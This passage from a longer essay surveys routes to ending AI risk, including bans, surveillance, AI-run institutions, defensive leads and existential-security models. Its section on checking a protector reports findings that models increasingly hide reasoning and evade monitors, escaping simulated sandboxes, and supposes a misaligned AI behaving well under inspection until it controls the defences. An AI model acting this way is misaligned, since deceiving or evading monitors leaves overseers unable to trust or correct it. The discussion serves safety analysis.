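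Extending a ban from "almost everyone" to "everyone" is harder than this suggests. The leading companies and their governments are the most able to resist a ban, and an exemption would give them a reason to enforce it on others. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states with nuclear weapons, and it might never have existed if it had required them to disarm first. Barten would also allow companies to build an advanced AI if they could prove that it was safe. That makes the rules less burdensome, but someone would still have to monitor everyone else.

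One reader objected that no state has ever been stable enough to enforce such rules permanently, and that a society that stable might lock in bad government even without superhuman AI. Barten expected people to keep their democracies and their freedom of expression, and only some industries and researchers to lose out. The reader answered that democracies try to rely as little as possible on the goodwill of those in power. Surveillance strong enough to enforce a ban for centuries would make everyone depend on that goodwill.

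### Technologies that need worldwide policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more general case for strong enforcement. It begins with a thought experiment in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 how to cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass, but other people would rediscover the method and pieces of glass would remain everywhere. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

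Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one. In its exact form, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

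- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting more than a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

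A technology can be a black ball in several ways. Bostrom mentions the race to superintelligence as a possible case of powerful actors gaining from dangerous acts. The other AI examples below extend the scheme:

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Anyone can train a dangerous AI at home |
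| A few powerful actors gain from dangerous acts | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A leading developer launches an unsafe AI to avoid losing its lead |
| Many actors each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Every company hands a few more decisions to AI each year |
| A hidden flaw surprises careful people | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Cautious developers wrongly believe that they have solved alignment |

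Better policing within each country is the main remedy for danger from small groups, while conflicts between states require global governance. A very dangerous technology that is also cheap requires both, because a worldwide catastrophe could start in a single country without effective policing. Neither remedy helps much against a flaw that everybody has missed.

Bostrom considers milder measures and finds most of them too weak. Changing people's motives does little if a few attackers are enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 10,000, which is four factors of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents a disaster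 only if the number required lies between the new number and the old one. That range is a factor of two, so the chance is log₁₀ 2 / 4, or about 7.5%.

*on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an EA Forum post, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This objection is weaker for AI, because a developer can cause one by mistake. But persuasion might work better on careless AI developers than on people who would use easily made nuclear bombs, because the developers usually want to live and some would stop if they understood the danger.

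### What such policing could look like

To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer system. AI looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. The authorities wouldn't have to break codes, since they could see whatever people typed. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately and does not say that anyone should build the system.

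A permanent AI ban could start with far less monitoring than Bostrom's system. As long as dangerous training requires a large data centre, inspectors can monitor those buildings and leave homes alone, as they would under the MIRI draft. But better algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible on home computers, unless the ban also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does. Enforcing that restriction for centuries would mean finding every small group with a promising idea, which would be difficult without something like Bostrom's system.

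Bostrom warns that waiting for clear evidence before building a global enforcement system could be too late, because the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. A government could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but future rulers could then switch it on for their own purposes, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

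Those rulers would also have less reason to fear their subjects. A leader who killed much of the population today would probably face a revolt and ruin the economy. Bostrom notes that an AI police force could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the workers. The same technology might also give the leader less reason to kill, since it would secure his or her power and create enough wealth for everyone. But people's safety would then depend on the leader's preferences.

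Designers could reduce the danger of abuse by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the system, and by showing officials only the information they need for each decision. These safeguards could work well against a corrupt official, but would do less against a world government whose members all shared a harmful ideology, because there would be no other government to resist it or to show that another way works better.

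### Institutions that could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that superhuman AI could make institutions far more stable than any in history. Human institutions change partly because leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials disobey or misunderstand orders. An AI doesn't have to age, and exact copies of it can fill every post. An institution's founders could also store a detailed record of their goals, or even a mind that later AIs could consult about cases nobody foresaw.

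Digital information can last a very long time if somebody keeps repairing it. Suppose an institution stores ten copies of its goals, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If it replaces lost copies at the end of each year, the chance of losing all ten in one year is one in 10²⁰. A disaster that affects every copy at once is much more likely, so the institution would have to keep the copies far apart and prevent anyone from attacking them all.

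Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone should do it.

This partly answers the objection that no government could enforce a ban forever. An institution run by AI might, but only if the AI reliably served the institution's purpose, and ensuring that is again the alignment problem. Barten's hope of ending the danger without solving alignment therefore fits a ban run by people better than one that must last a million years. Enforcing a ban may still require less of an AI than running an economy does, since the AI could have narrow duties and no power to write new rules.

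Such stability would also preserve mistakes. If the founders banned a harmless kind of research, or forgot to protect some group of people, the institution might enforce the error for longer than humanity has existed. The founders could let later generations amend the rules, but a later generation might then repeal the ban on dangerous AI. They could let people change everything except that ban, but somebody would still have to define dangerous AI, and many mistakes would occur in that definition.

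### Outgrowing every later AI

Shulman's comment below Barten's post rejects the assumption that a permanent ban is necessary. If an AI is trustworthy enough to do research and run industry and security forces, it can push technology close to its limits and build a huge industrial base from unclaimed resources in space. A hostile AI that appears later might catch up in technology, but it would have far fewer resources. Shulman describes defences against several kinds of attack:

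- **Biological weapons:** physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation keep germs away from people.
- **Cyberattacks:** the defenders can afford to find and fix every flaw that a much poorer attacker could discover.
- **Nuclear weapons:** millions of interceptors and drones meet each attempted attack, and people can live far apart in space or keep backup copies of their minds.

A simple model shows how large a lead the defenders might need. Suppose they have to spend *c* times as much as an attacker to stop an attack, and their resources double every *d* years. The attacker starts *T* years later with the resources that the defenders had at the beginning, and then grows equally fast. The defenders always have 2^(*T*/*d*) times as much as the attacker, so they can hold out if

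*T* > *d* × log₂ *c*.

Defenders can make up for a very large disadvantage if they have enough time to grow. If defence takes 1,000 times as many resources as attack, and resources double every year, a lead of about ten years is enough. If defence takes a million times as many, the lead has to be about twenty years.

The defenders may not have a long enough lead, since the leading AI companies are only months apart. If resources double every year, a six-month lead would give the defenders only 1.4 times the attacker's resources. To get a thousandfold advantage in six months, they would have to double their resources every 18 days. Shulman's approach would therefore need some temporary restriction on rivals while the defenders build up their advantage, unless growth is that fast or most of the early competitors also have aligned AI and help with the defence.

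Some attacks might succeed however much the defenders spend. Shulman considers "vacuum collapse", a hypothetical process in which a change in the basic state of empty space would spread and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could cause a collapse, Shulman expects the much larger civilisation to discover this first and enforce a ban, by agreement if possible. That seems likely if those with the most resources usually make discoveries first. But the larger civilisation would have to look for such dangers without setting one off, and it would have to enforce the ban on everyone.

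Shulman concludes that a ban would have to continue after AGI arrives almost entirely because of failures to align it. An AI that people can trust to expand industry and improve itself can also protect them. If they can't trust it to do those things, they can't trust it to protect them either, so they need a ban.

### Consent and feasibility

Barten replied that an AI aligned with people would have to wait for their permission. If something alien and more powerful than humans began building an industrial base in space, most people would probably be terrified and want to restrain it, even if its makers said it shared human values. Even if experts agreed that the expansion was necessary, they might need a long time to convince voters and governments, if they could at all.

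Another reader thought an aligned superintelligence could persuade people to do what was necessary. But people might ignore its advice, knowing that a misaligned one would be just as persuasive.

Shulman expects competition to pressure anyone who hesitates. Very fast industrial growth could allow one country to disarm its rivals safely, so the others would have to match it, stop it or make a deal they could verify. If no deal worked, every remaining option would look frightening and abrupt. This helps explain why governments might go ahead despite public fear, but it doesn't address Barten's point about consent. It also weakens Shulman's suggestion that the expansion would not violate any country's sovereignty. A country that can disarm all the others has already reduced their independence, even if all its factories are in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also forbids states to claim territory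 there, and Shulman accepts that governments might have to revise it.

Barten also doubts that an AI able to take over the world would necessarily be able to build a large industrial base in space. Another commenter feared a long, possibly permanent, period in which AI is smart enough to kill everyone but not smart enough to save them. During that period, giving defenders more resources might not help, because protecting a power grid, for example, means anticipating every plan that could sabotage it. Shulman's model of an enormous lead could still be right for the distant future, but it is little help against the first dangerous AI.

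The two also disagreed about what alignment research can do for regulation. Shulman thinks doubt about misalignment is the main obstacle to strict rules, and that research demonstrating a high risk could therefore do more than anything else to change governments' minds. In Barten's experience of the public debate, people readily believe that AI could be misaligned but doubt that it will soon be powerful enough to take over. AI's progress since 2023 has probably made the doubt about its power harder to maintain, though governments have mostly continued to race.

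### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

An AI that protects the world would have to make some decisions faster than people can review them. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much such power AI should have. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

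The article also included earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be necessary to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

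Amodei responded the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks and that he thought AI might need limits on recursive self-improvement.

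The two sides may agree more than headlines suggest, since both say publicly that they want people to keep control of society as a whole. They disagree about particular tasks, which matters more for protection. A government could let AI shoot down missiles under rules set by voters, but deciding which foreign laboratory is dangerous enough to attack is closer to governing. A protecting AI might have to do both within minutes, and if its makers required a vote before each decision, a faster hostile AI could win.

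An AI that protects the world would be harder to test than a self-driving car, though Mills reported that people who favour handing over more decisions to AI often compare the two. They argue that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Regulators can get those statistics by comparing accidents over millions of trips, but they can't watch an AI protect the world from a thousand hostile superintelligences before deciding whether to trust it. They would have to rely on simulations and smaller tasks, and an AI that wanted power could behave well in those until it controlled the defences.

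### Checking the protector

Monitoring could reveal that kind of deception, but it is becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI's "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one AI to monitor another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting.

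In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models were getting better at solving hard problems without visible reasoning, and at controlling what their reasoning showed when testers asked them to. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI added that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of the properties monitors depend on were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

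OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found some of the causes. Better initial training and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI measured these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

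Suppose an AI is inspected before a permanent handover to it as protector. There is a 10% chance that it is secretly misaligned, and the inspection always passes an aligned AI. If the inspection catches 90% of misaligned AIs, an AI that passes still has a 1.1% chance of being misaligned. If it catches only half, the chance is 5.3%. Repeating the inspection wouldn't help much if the AI could fool it the same way each time.

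These findings are about today's models, most of which could not take over the world. Researchers may develop better ways to examine what happens inside an AI, and more capable AIs could help them. But people would have to trust a protector far more capable than the models AISI tested, and checking it would probably be harder than checking today's models.

A ban enforced by people has a similar problem if inspectors use AI to search data and watch laboratories. A misaligned AI could report violations that never happened or hide real ones. Governments could limit the damage by using several AIs from different developers and having people decide whether to punish violations. They could also replace a faulty inspection AI much more easily than one that ran their armies and most of their industry.

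### How the routes would fail

| Route | What it must assume | A likely failure | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban enforced by people | Powerful states keep cooperating, and inspectors keep up with better algorithms | The rules weaken or somebody evades them | Good if people notice before anyone builds a dangerous AI |
| A ban enforced by AI | The AI is aligned and its founders chose good rules | The AI permanently enforces a tyranny or a mistaken rule | Poor unless the founders left people a way to change it |
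| An aligned AI that outgrows later ones | The AI is aligned, gets a large enough lead and can block every cheap attack | The protector takes over, or an attack gets through | Very poor if the protector takes over, possibly good after a limited attack |

A ban enforced by people is the least likely of these to last forever, but it gives people the most chances to correct a mistake. There would often be visible signs that it was starting to fail, such as a state expelling inspectors or an agency losing its funding, though a small secret group might evade it without any warning. The two routes that depend on AI could last much longer, but their worst failures would come from the protector itself, after people had lost the power to replace it.

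Under either AI-based route, whoever controlled the AI could abuse it. A defensive AI wouldn't have to watch everyone's homes, as an AI police force would, but its owner could still use the AI's industrial capacity to disarm other states, so it would also need independent oversight. Spreading control among several countries would reduce the risk of abuse, though they would have to agree quickly enough to stop an attack.

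People don't have to commit permanently to one route. One commenter replied to Barten that most approaches combine regulation with new technology. Regulation gives developers time to build better defences, and those defences make the rules easier to enforce, until the world is secure. This assumes AI develops slowly enough for each step to help with the next. Combining the two would also postpone the decision to trust an AI with permanent protection until people had better ways to check it. If alignment turned out to be impossible, however, the temporary ban would have to become permanent, and people would have to enforce it themselves or with AIs too weak to be dangerous.

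## Existential security as the end state

A permanent ban on dangerous AI would still leave the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of yet. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including about one in ten from unaligned AI. If the risks are independent, removing the AI risk would leave a chance of about 7%. Ord's goal, existential security, is therefore broader than ending the acute risk period. He describes it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

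### Preserving and protecting humanity's potential

Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. A world government that kept everyone safe from AI through permanent tyranny would therefore be an existential catastrophe.

Reaching existential security involves both preserving and protecting humanity's potential. Preserving it means getting out of immediate danger through direct work on the most pressing risks and quick changes to norms and institutions. Protecting it means building lasting safeguards, including institutions patient and prudent enough to handle risks that don't exist yet. Ord compares preserving to fighting the latest fire and protecting to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. People can work on both at once without foreseeing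 every future danger, as long as they set up a world that will take new dangers seriously when they appear.

The long reflection on what kind of future humanity wants comes after existential security, followed by the attempt to achieve that future. MIRI's chain has a similar order. Reflection needs security first because it could take a long time. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries of reflection, compared with 90% at a risk of 1% per century.

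Ord's standard of safety is that the total risk over humanity's whole future must be small. He doesn't require zero risk and thinks trying to reach it could do harm. Each generation can use a little of a fixed "risk budget", but the budget has to last for all of them. A few decades without AI risk would use less of the budget, but wouldn't limit how much risk later generations take.

### How risk adds up over time

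Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate at time *t*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe during a very short interval d*t* is 1 − *h*(*t*)d*t*. Multiplying these chances together for every interval up to time *T* gives the chance of surviving until then:

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The integral is the area under the hazard curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this area cumulative risk when it covers the whole future. It can be larger than 1, so it isn't itself a probability.

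| Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

If the hazard rate stays constant, the area under its curve grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. Ord's example is a constant risk of 1% per century. That would be far better than today's level, but humanity would last only 100 more centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already existed. Its chance of lasting 500 centuries would be under 1%.

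Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These risks add up to only 10%, however many centuries pass. The chance of never having a catastrophe is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%.

The starting level of risk still matters a great deal, as does how fast it falls. With a starting risk of 20%, the chance of never failing would be only 12% if the risk fell by a tenth each century, but 65% if it halved each century.

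Ord thinks a steady fall in existential risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some work lowers it in many centuries at once. An institution that manages one new danger well can also manage the next. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case new ones will eventually stop appearing.

In theory, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if cumulative risk is finite. This rules out any constant hazard, however small, and even some that keep falling. If the risk were 1% in the first century, half that in the second, a third of the original 1% in the third and so on, the total would grow without limit. But it would grow so slowly that humanity would still have about an 87% chance of surviving a million centuries. A constant risk can also be acceptable if the future has an end. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up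 to about 1% over a trillion years. In practice, existential security requires cumulative risk to stay low for as long as humanity's future could last.

### What a temporary halt changes

Suppose that governments stop every dangerous activity for *D* years, so that the hazard rate is zero, and then let everything resume exactly where it left off. The hazard that would have applied at time *t* now applies at *t* + *D*. Cumulative risk is

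0 + ∫ *h*(*t* − *D*) d*t* from *D* to ∞ = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t* from 0 to ∞.

This is the same as without the halt, so the chance of long-run survival is also the same.

For example, suppose the hazard is 1% a year for 50 years and zero afterwards. The chance of long-run survival is then 61%. A perfectly safe 20-year halt at the start doesn't change this, because the same 50 years of hazard follow it. The halt does raise the chance that humanity is still there in 50 years from 61% to 74%, which benefits the people who live longer. If people use the halt to halve the later hazard, the chance of long-run survival rises to 78%.

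The calculation also assumes that the hazard depends on the stage of development, not the date. Some safeguards may improve over time however fast the technology develops. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard rate is the level of risky technology multiplied by an index of remaining vulnerability, which falls as (1 + *t*)⁻² regardless of that level. If the technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Slower growth helps here because safety work continues at its usual speed. A halt to AI could help in the same way if alignment theory, biosecurity or diplomacy advanced during it.

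Some technologies are dangerous for as long as they exist, so permanently halting all progress would leave the world with their hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and enough repeats would end in catastrophe. Where the danger comes only from developing something new, stopping reduces it to zero. In the basic version of this second case, changing the pace of development changes when the risky experiments happen but not the total risk. A permanent ban on superintelligence could therefore remove most of the risk from AI, but the risk from nuclear weapons would keep adding up, without whatever help a safe superintelligence might have given.

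### A short dangerous period and a steep fall

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper about the value of reducing existential risk, gives a simple model of a "time of perils". Humanity faces a high risk *r* in each of the next *N* centuries. If it survives them, the risk per century drops to a much lower level, written here as *s*, and stays there. The chance of reaching safety is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. If each century counts equally, the model gives the expected number of further centuries that humanity survives:

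[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] × (1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᴺ × (1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term covers the dangerous period and can never be more than (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries if *r* is 20%. The second is the chance of reaching safety multiplied by how long safety would then last. With *r* at 20%, the totals are:

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of reaching safety | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
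|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 65 centuries | 641 | 6,401 |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 5 | 15 | 119 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity almost certainly won't survive it, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one of whom has to survive a weekend and the other a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die before the year is over.

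Even if the dangerous period is short, humanity can expect a very long future only if the risk then falls very low and stays there. If the risk falls from 20% to 1% per century after two centuries, humanity can expect about 65 more centuries, and each further tenfold reduction makes that about ten times as long. If the risk fell to 0.01% after two centuries, stayed there for ten and then returned to 20%, the expected total would be about 10 centuries, compared with 6,401 if it stayed at 0.01%. A treaty that made the world extremely safe for a thousand years and then collapsed would gain humanity about a thousand years if the old danger returned in full.

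### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Shulman thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long, for seven reasons:

1. Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
2. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will protect them from biological threats.
3. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the resulting nuclear winter.
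4. Local production will let supply chains regrow after a disruption.
5. Space settlements will survive local disasters on Earth.
6. Aligned AI will block misaligned AI and many other threats.
7. Advanced technology will make stable policies possible, such as treaties that AI police enforce for billions of years.

The last reason includes a general argument about stability. A civilisation that keeps changing will move from one condition to another until it reaches one that lasts, so it is likely to end up somewhere stable. That stable condition could be terrible, but most of the other reasons on the list give hope for a safe one.

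Shulman doesn't need to be sure that humanity will reach a very low-risk state to expect a long future. If there is a 50% chance of reaching a state with a risk of one in a million per century, humanity can expect about 500,000 more centuries on average, even if it otherwise ends almost immediately. But this still leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe. Existential security requires the total risk to be low, so achieving it means making the low-risk state much more likely.

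*The discount rate is not zero*, the EA Forum post to which Shulman was replying, expects the risk to persist because old threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous technologies become easier to get. The post also warns that an aligned AI could later become misaligned. It estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.2% per century. One commenter added that the risk grows with the number of dangerous actors, so a world that can survive with ten laboratories handling the deadliest germs might not survive with a hundred. Another thought that attacks by misaligned AIs could keep the risk at 1–5% per century even after somebody had built an aligned one. At that rate, humanity could expect only 20 to 100 more centuries. Shulman answered that aligned AIs would vastly outnumber any new misaligned AI.

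Thorstad doubts three common arguments for a steep fall in risk. The first is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will grow more patient, prudent and united, but Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. Thorstad argues that a world government would have 20 times as much reason to prevent a global catastrophe as a country with 5% of the world's population has now, because it would represent 20 times as many people. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks the fall in risk has to be far larger than 20-fold. This calculation leaves out the fact that a single world government would have no rivals to race or fight. Thorstad's doubts about patience are probably better founded, since voters may well reject a government that sacrifices much more for future generations than they would themselves.

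The second argument is about wealth. An earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work predicted that risk would rise and then fall as societies grew richer, because rich people have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Thorstad objected that this version attributed the risk to consumption, when most of it comes from new technology, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. In the December 2024 version, better technology raises the hazard directly, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce it. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the planner eventually gives up so much that cumulative risk is finite, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers Thorstad's criticism. It does answer the objection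 about consumption, but the world has no single planner. Each country gets only part of the benefit when it makes everyone safer, so countries acting separately will probably spend too little on safety.

The third argument relies on space settlement, which would protect humanity well against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks combined at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few people on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but nobody will build them for many millennia, which is far too late if the dangerous period has to be short.

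Thorstad explicitly sets aside a fourth argument, that AI itself could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. These doubts therefore leave the sixth and seventh of Shulman's reasons largely untouched. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists what that route would require:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
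- It also prevents anyone from using a misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. They probably aren't independent. Bernard notes that an AI able to solve other existential risks is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned AI, which would raise the combined chance. But most of the conditions have to hold forever, and an ordinary solution to alignment would not guarantee that, because it only makes a particular system safe when its developers release it.

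### One transition or a recurring danger

A model that assumes the same risk in every century may misdescribe AI, because much of the danger probably comes from a single transition. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, starts from the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction used in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. That rate sounds plausible for the near future, but if it stayed constant, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The reply argues that this is much too pessimistic. Nuclear war can happen in any year, but the danger from superintelligence may end if it turns out to be impossible or if people survive its arrival.

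Uncertainty about when the transition will happen can make a single risk look like a persistent one. One participant in the debate about Thorstad's work gave an example in which one step carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and everything else is safe, but nobody knows when people will take that step. The chance that they take it in the next century is one in three. If they don't, the chance for the following century is one in four, then one in five, and so on. Estimated from today, the chance of a catastrophe is about 17% in the first century, 0.8% in the tenth and 0.01% in the hundredth. The risk per century falls slowly and never reaches zero, even though humanity is certain to be safe once it has survived the step.

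This objection is less to Thorstad's model than to the numbers people put into it. A single transition is a dangerous period of one century followed by a steep fall in risk. The reply explains how risk could fall that steeply without any great increase in wisdom, which Thorstad's three arguments don't. But it concedes that some risk might persist after the transition unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

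Other dangers would also remain. Suppose the world faces a 20% risk from AI in the next century and none after that, but pandemics and wars pose a 1% risk in every later century. Humanity could then expect about 80 more centuries. Permanently ending the risk from AI would be a huge improvement, but it would not achieve existential security by Ord's standard.

### Resilience and whether it needs an end state

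Some researchers would rather make society better at coping with AI than look for an act that ends the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast the effects arrive. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides alignment. They think resilience is the most neglected of these and should become central. They see institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform to keep working.

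The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, defines resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience to cyberattacks means helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses, and paying outsiders to report flaws. Resilience to biological attacks means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Restrictions might gain a few months, and one breakthrough in cheap training could undo them. AI will also not be the last dangerous technology, so governments that rely on restrictions may need new powers over research for each new one.

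On this view, the danger does not end at any particular moment. People keep adapting as technology changes, as they have with computer security since the first internet worms. Ord's account is closer to this than the phrase "end state" suggests, because it also relies on better institutions and greater resilience and allows some risk in every century. Ord adds a condition on how risk changes over time, and that condition applies to resilience too.

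Suppose there are λ dangerous incidents per century, each with a small chance *q* of becoming an existential catastrophe. The hazard rate is then roughly λ*q*. Restrictions mostly reduce λ, while resilience mostly reduces *q*. With ten incidents per century and a 1% chance for each, the hazard is about 10% per century. If wider access to technology doubles the number of incidents every century, society has to halve *q* every century just to keep the hazard at 10%, and even that would make a catastrophe almost certain in the long run. Resilience therefore has to keep improving faster than the dangers grow, though it doesn't have to reach a fixed endpoint. It doesn't have to keep outpacing the dangers if the aim is only to get through the next few decades with as little harm as possible.

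Computer security is an encouraging but limited precedent. Defenders learned from worms that did billions of dollars of damage, though the Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that attackers had the upper hand for a while. Nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, so resilience against one has to be in place beforehand and has to stop smaller incidents from growing. Whether it can do so depends on how fast a dangerous AI could act. People would have time to notice and respond if the AI had to work through slow human organisations, as Kapoor and colleagues expect of most of AI's effects, but very little time if it could disable those organisations within days. The essay is also mainly about people misusing AI, and its measures are less obviously useful against a superintelligence that pursues its own goals.

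Resilience and a halt can support each other. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can gain valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. During a five-year pause, hospitals could repair their software and governments could set up DNA screening. Unlike alignment research, most of this work could begin without a scientific breakthrough, and it would still be useful if the pause ended early.
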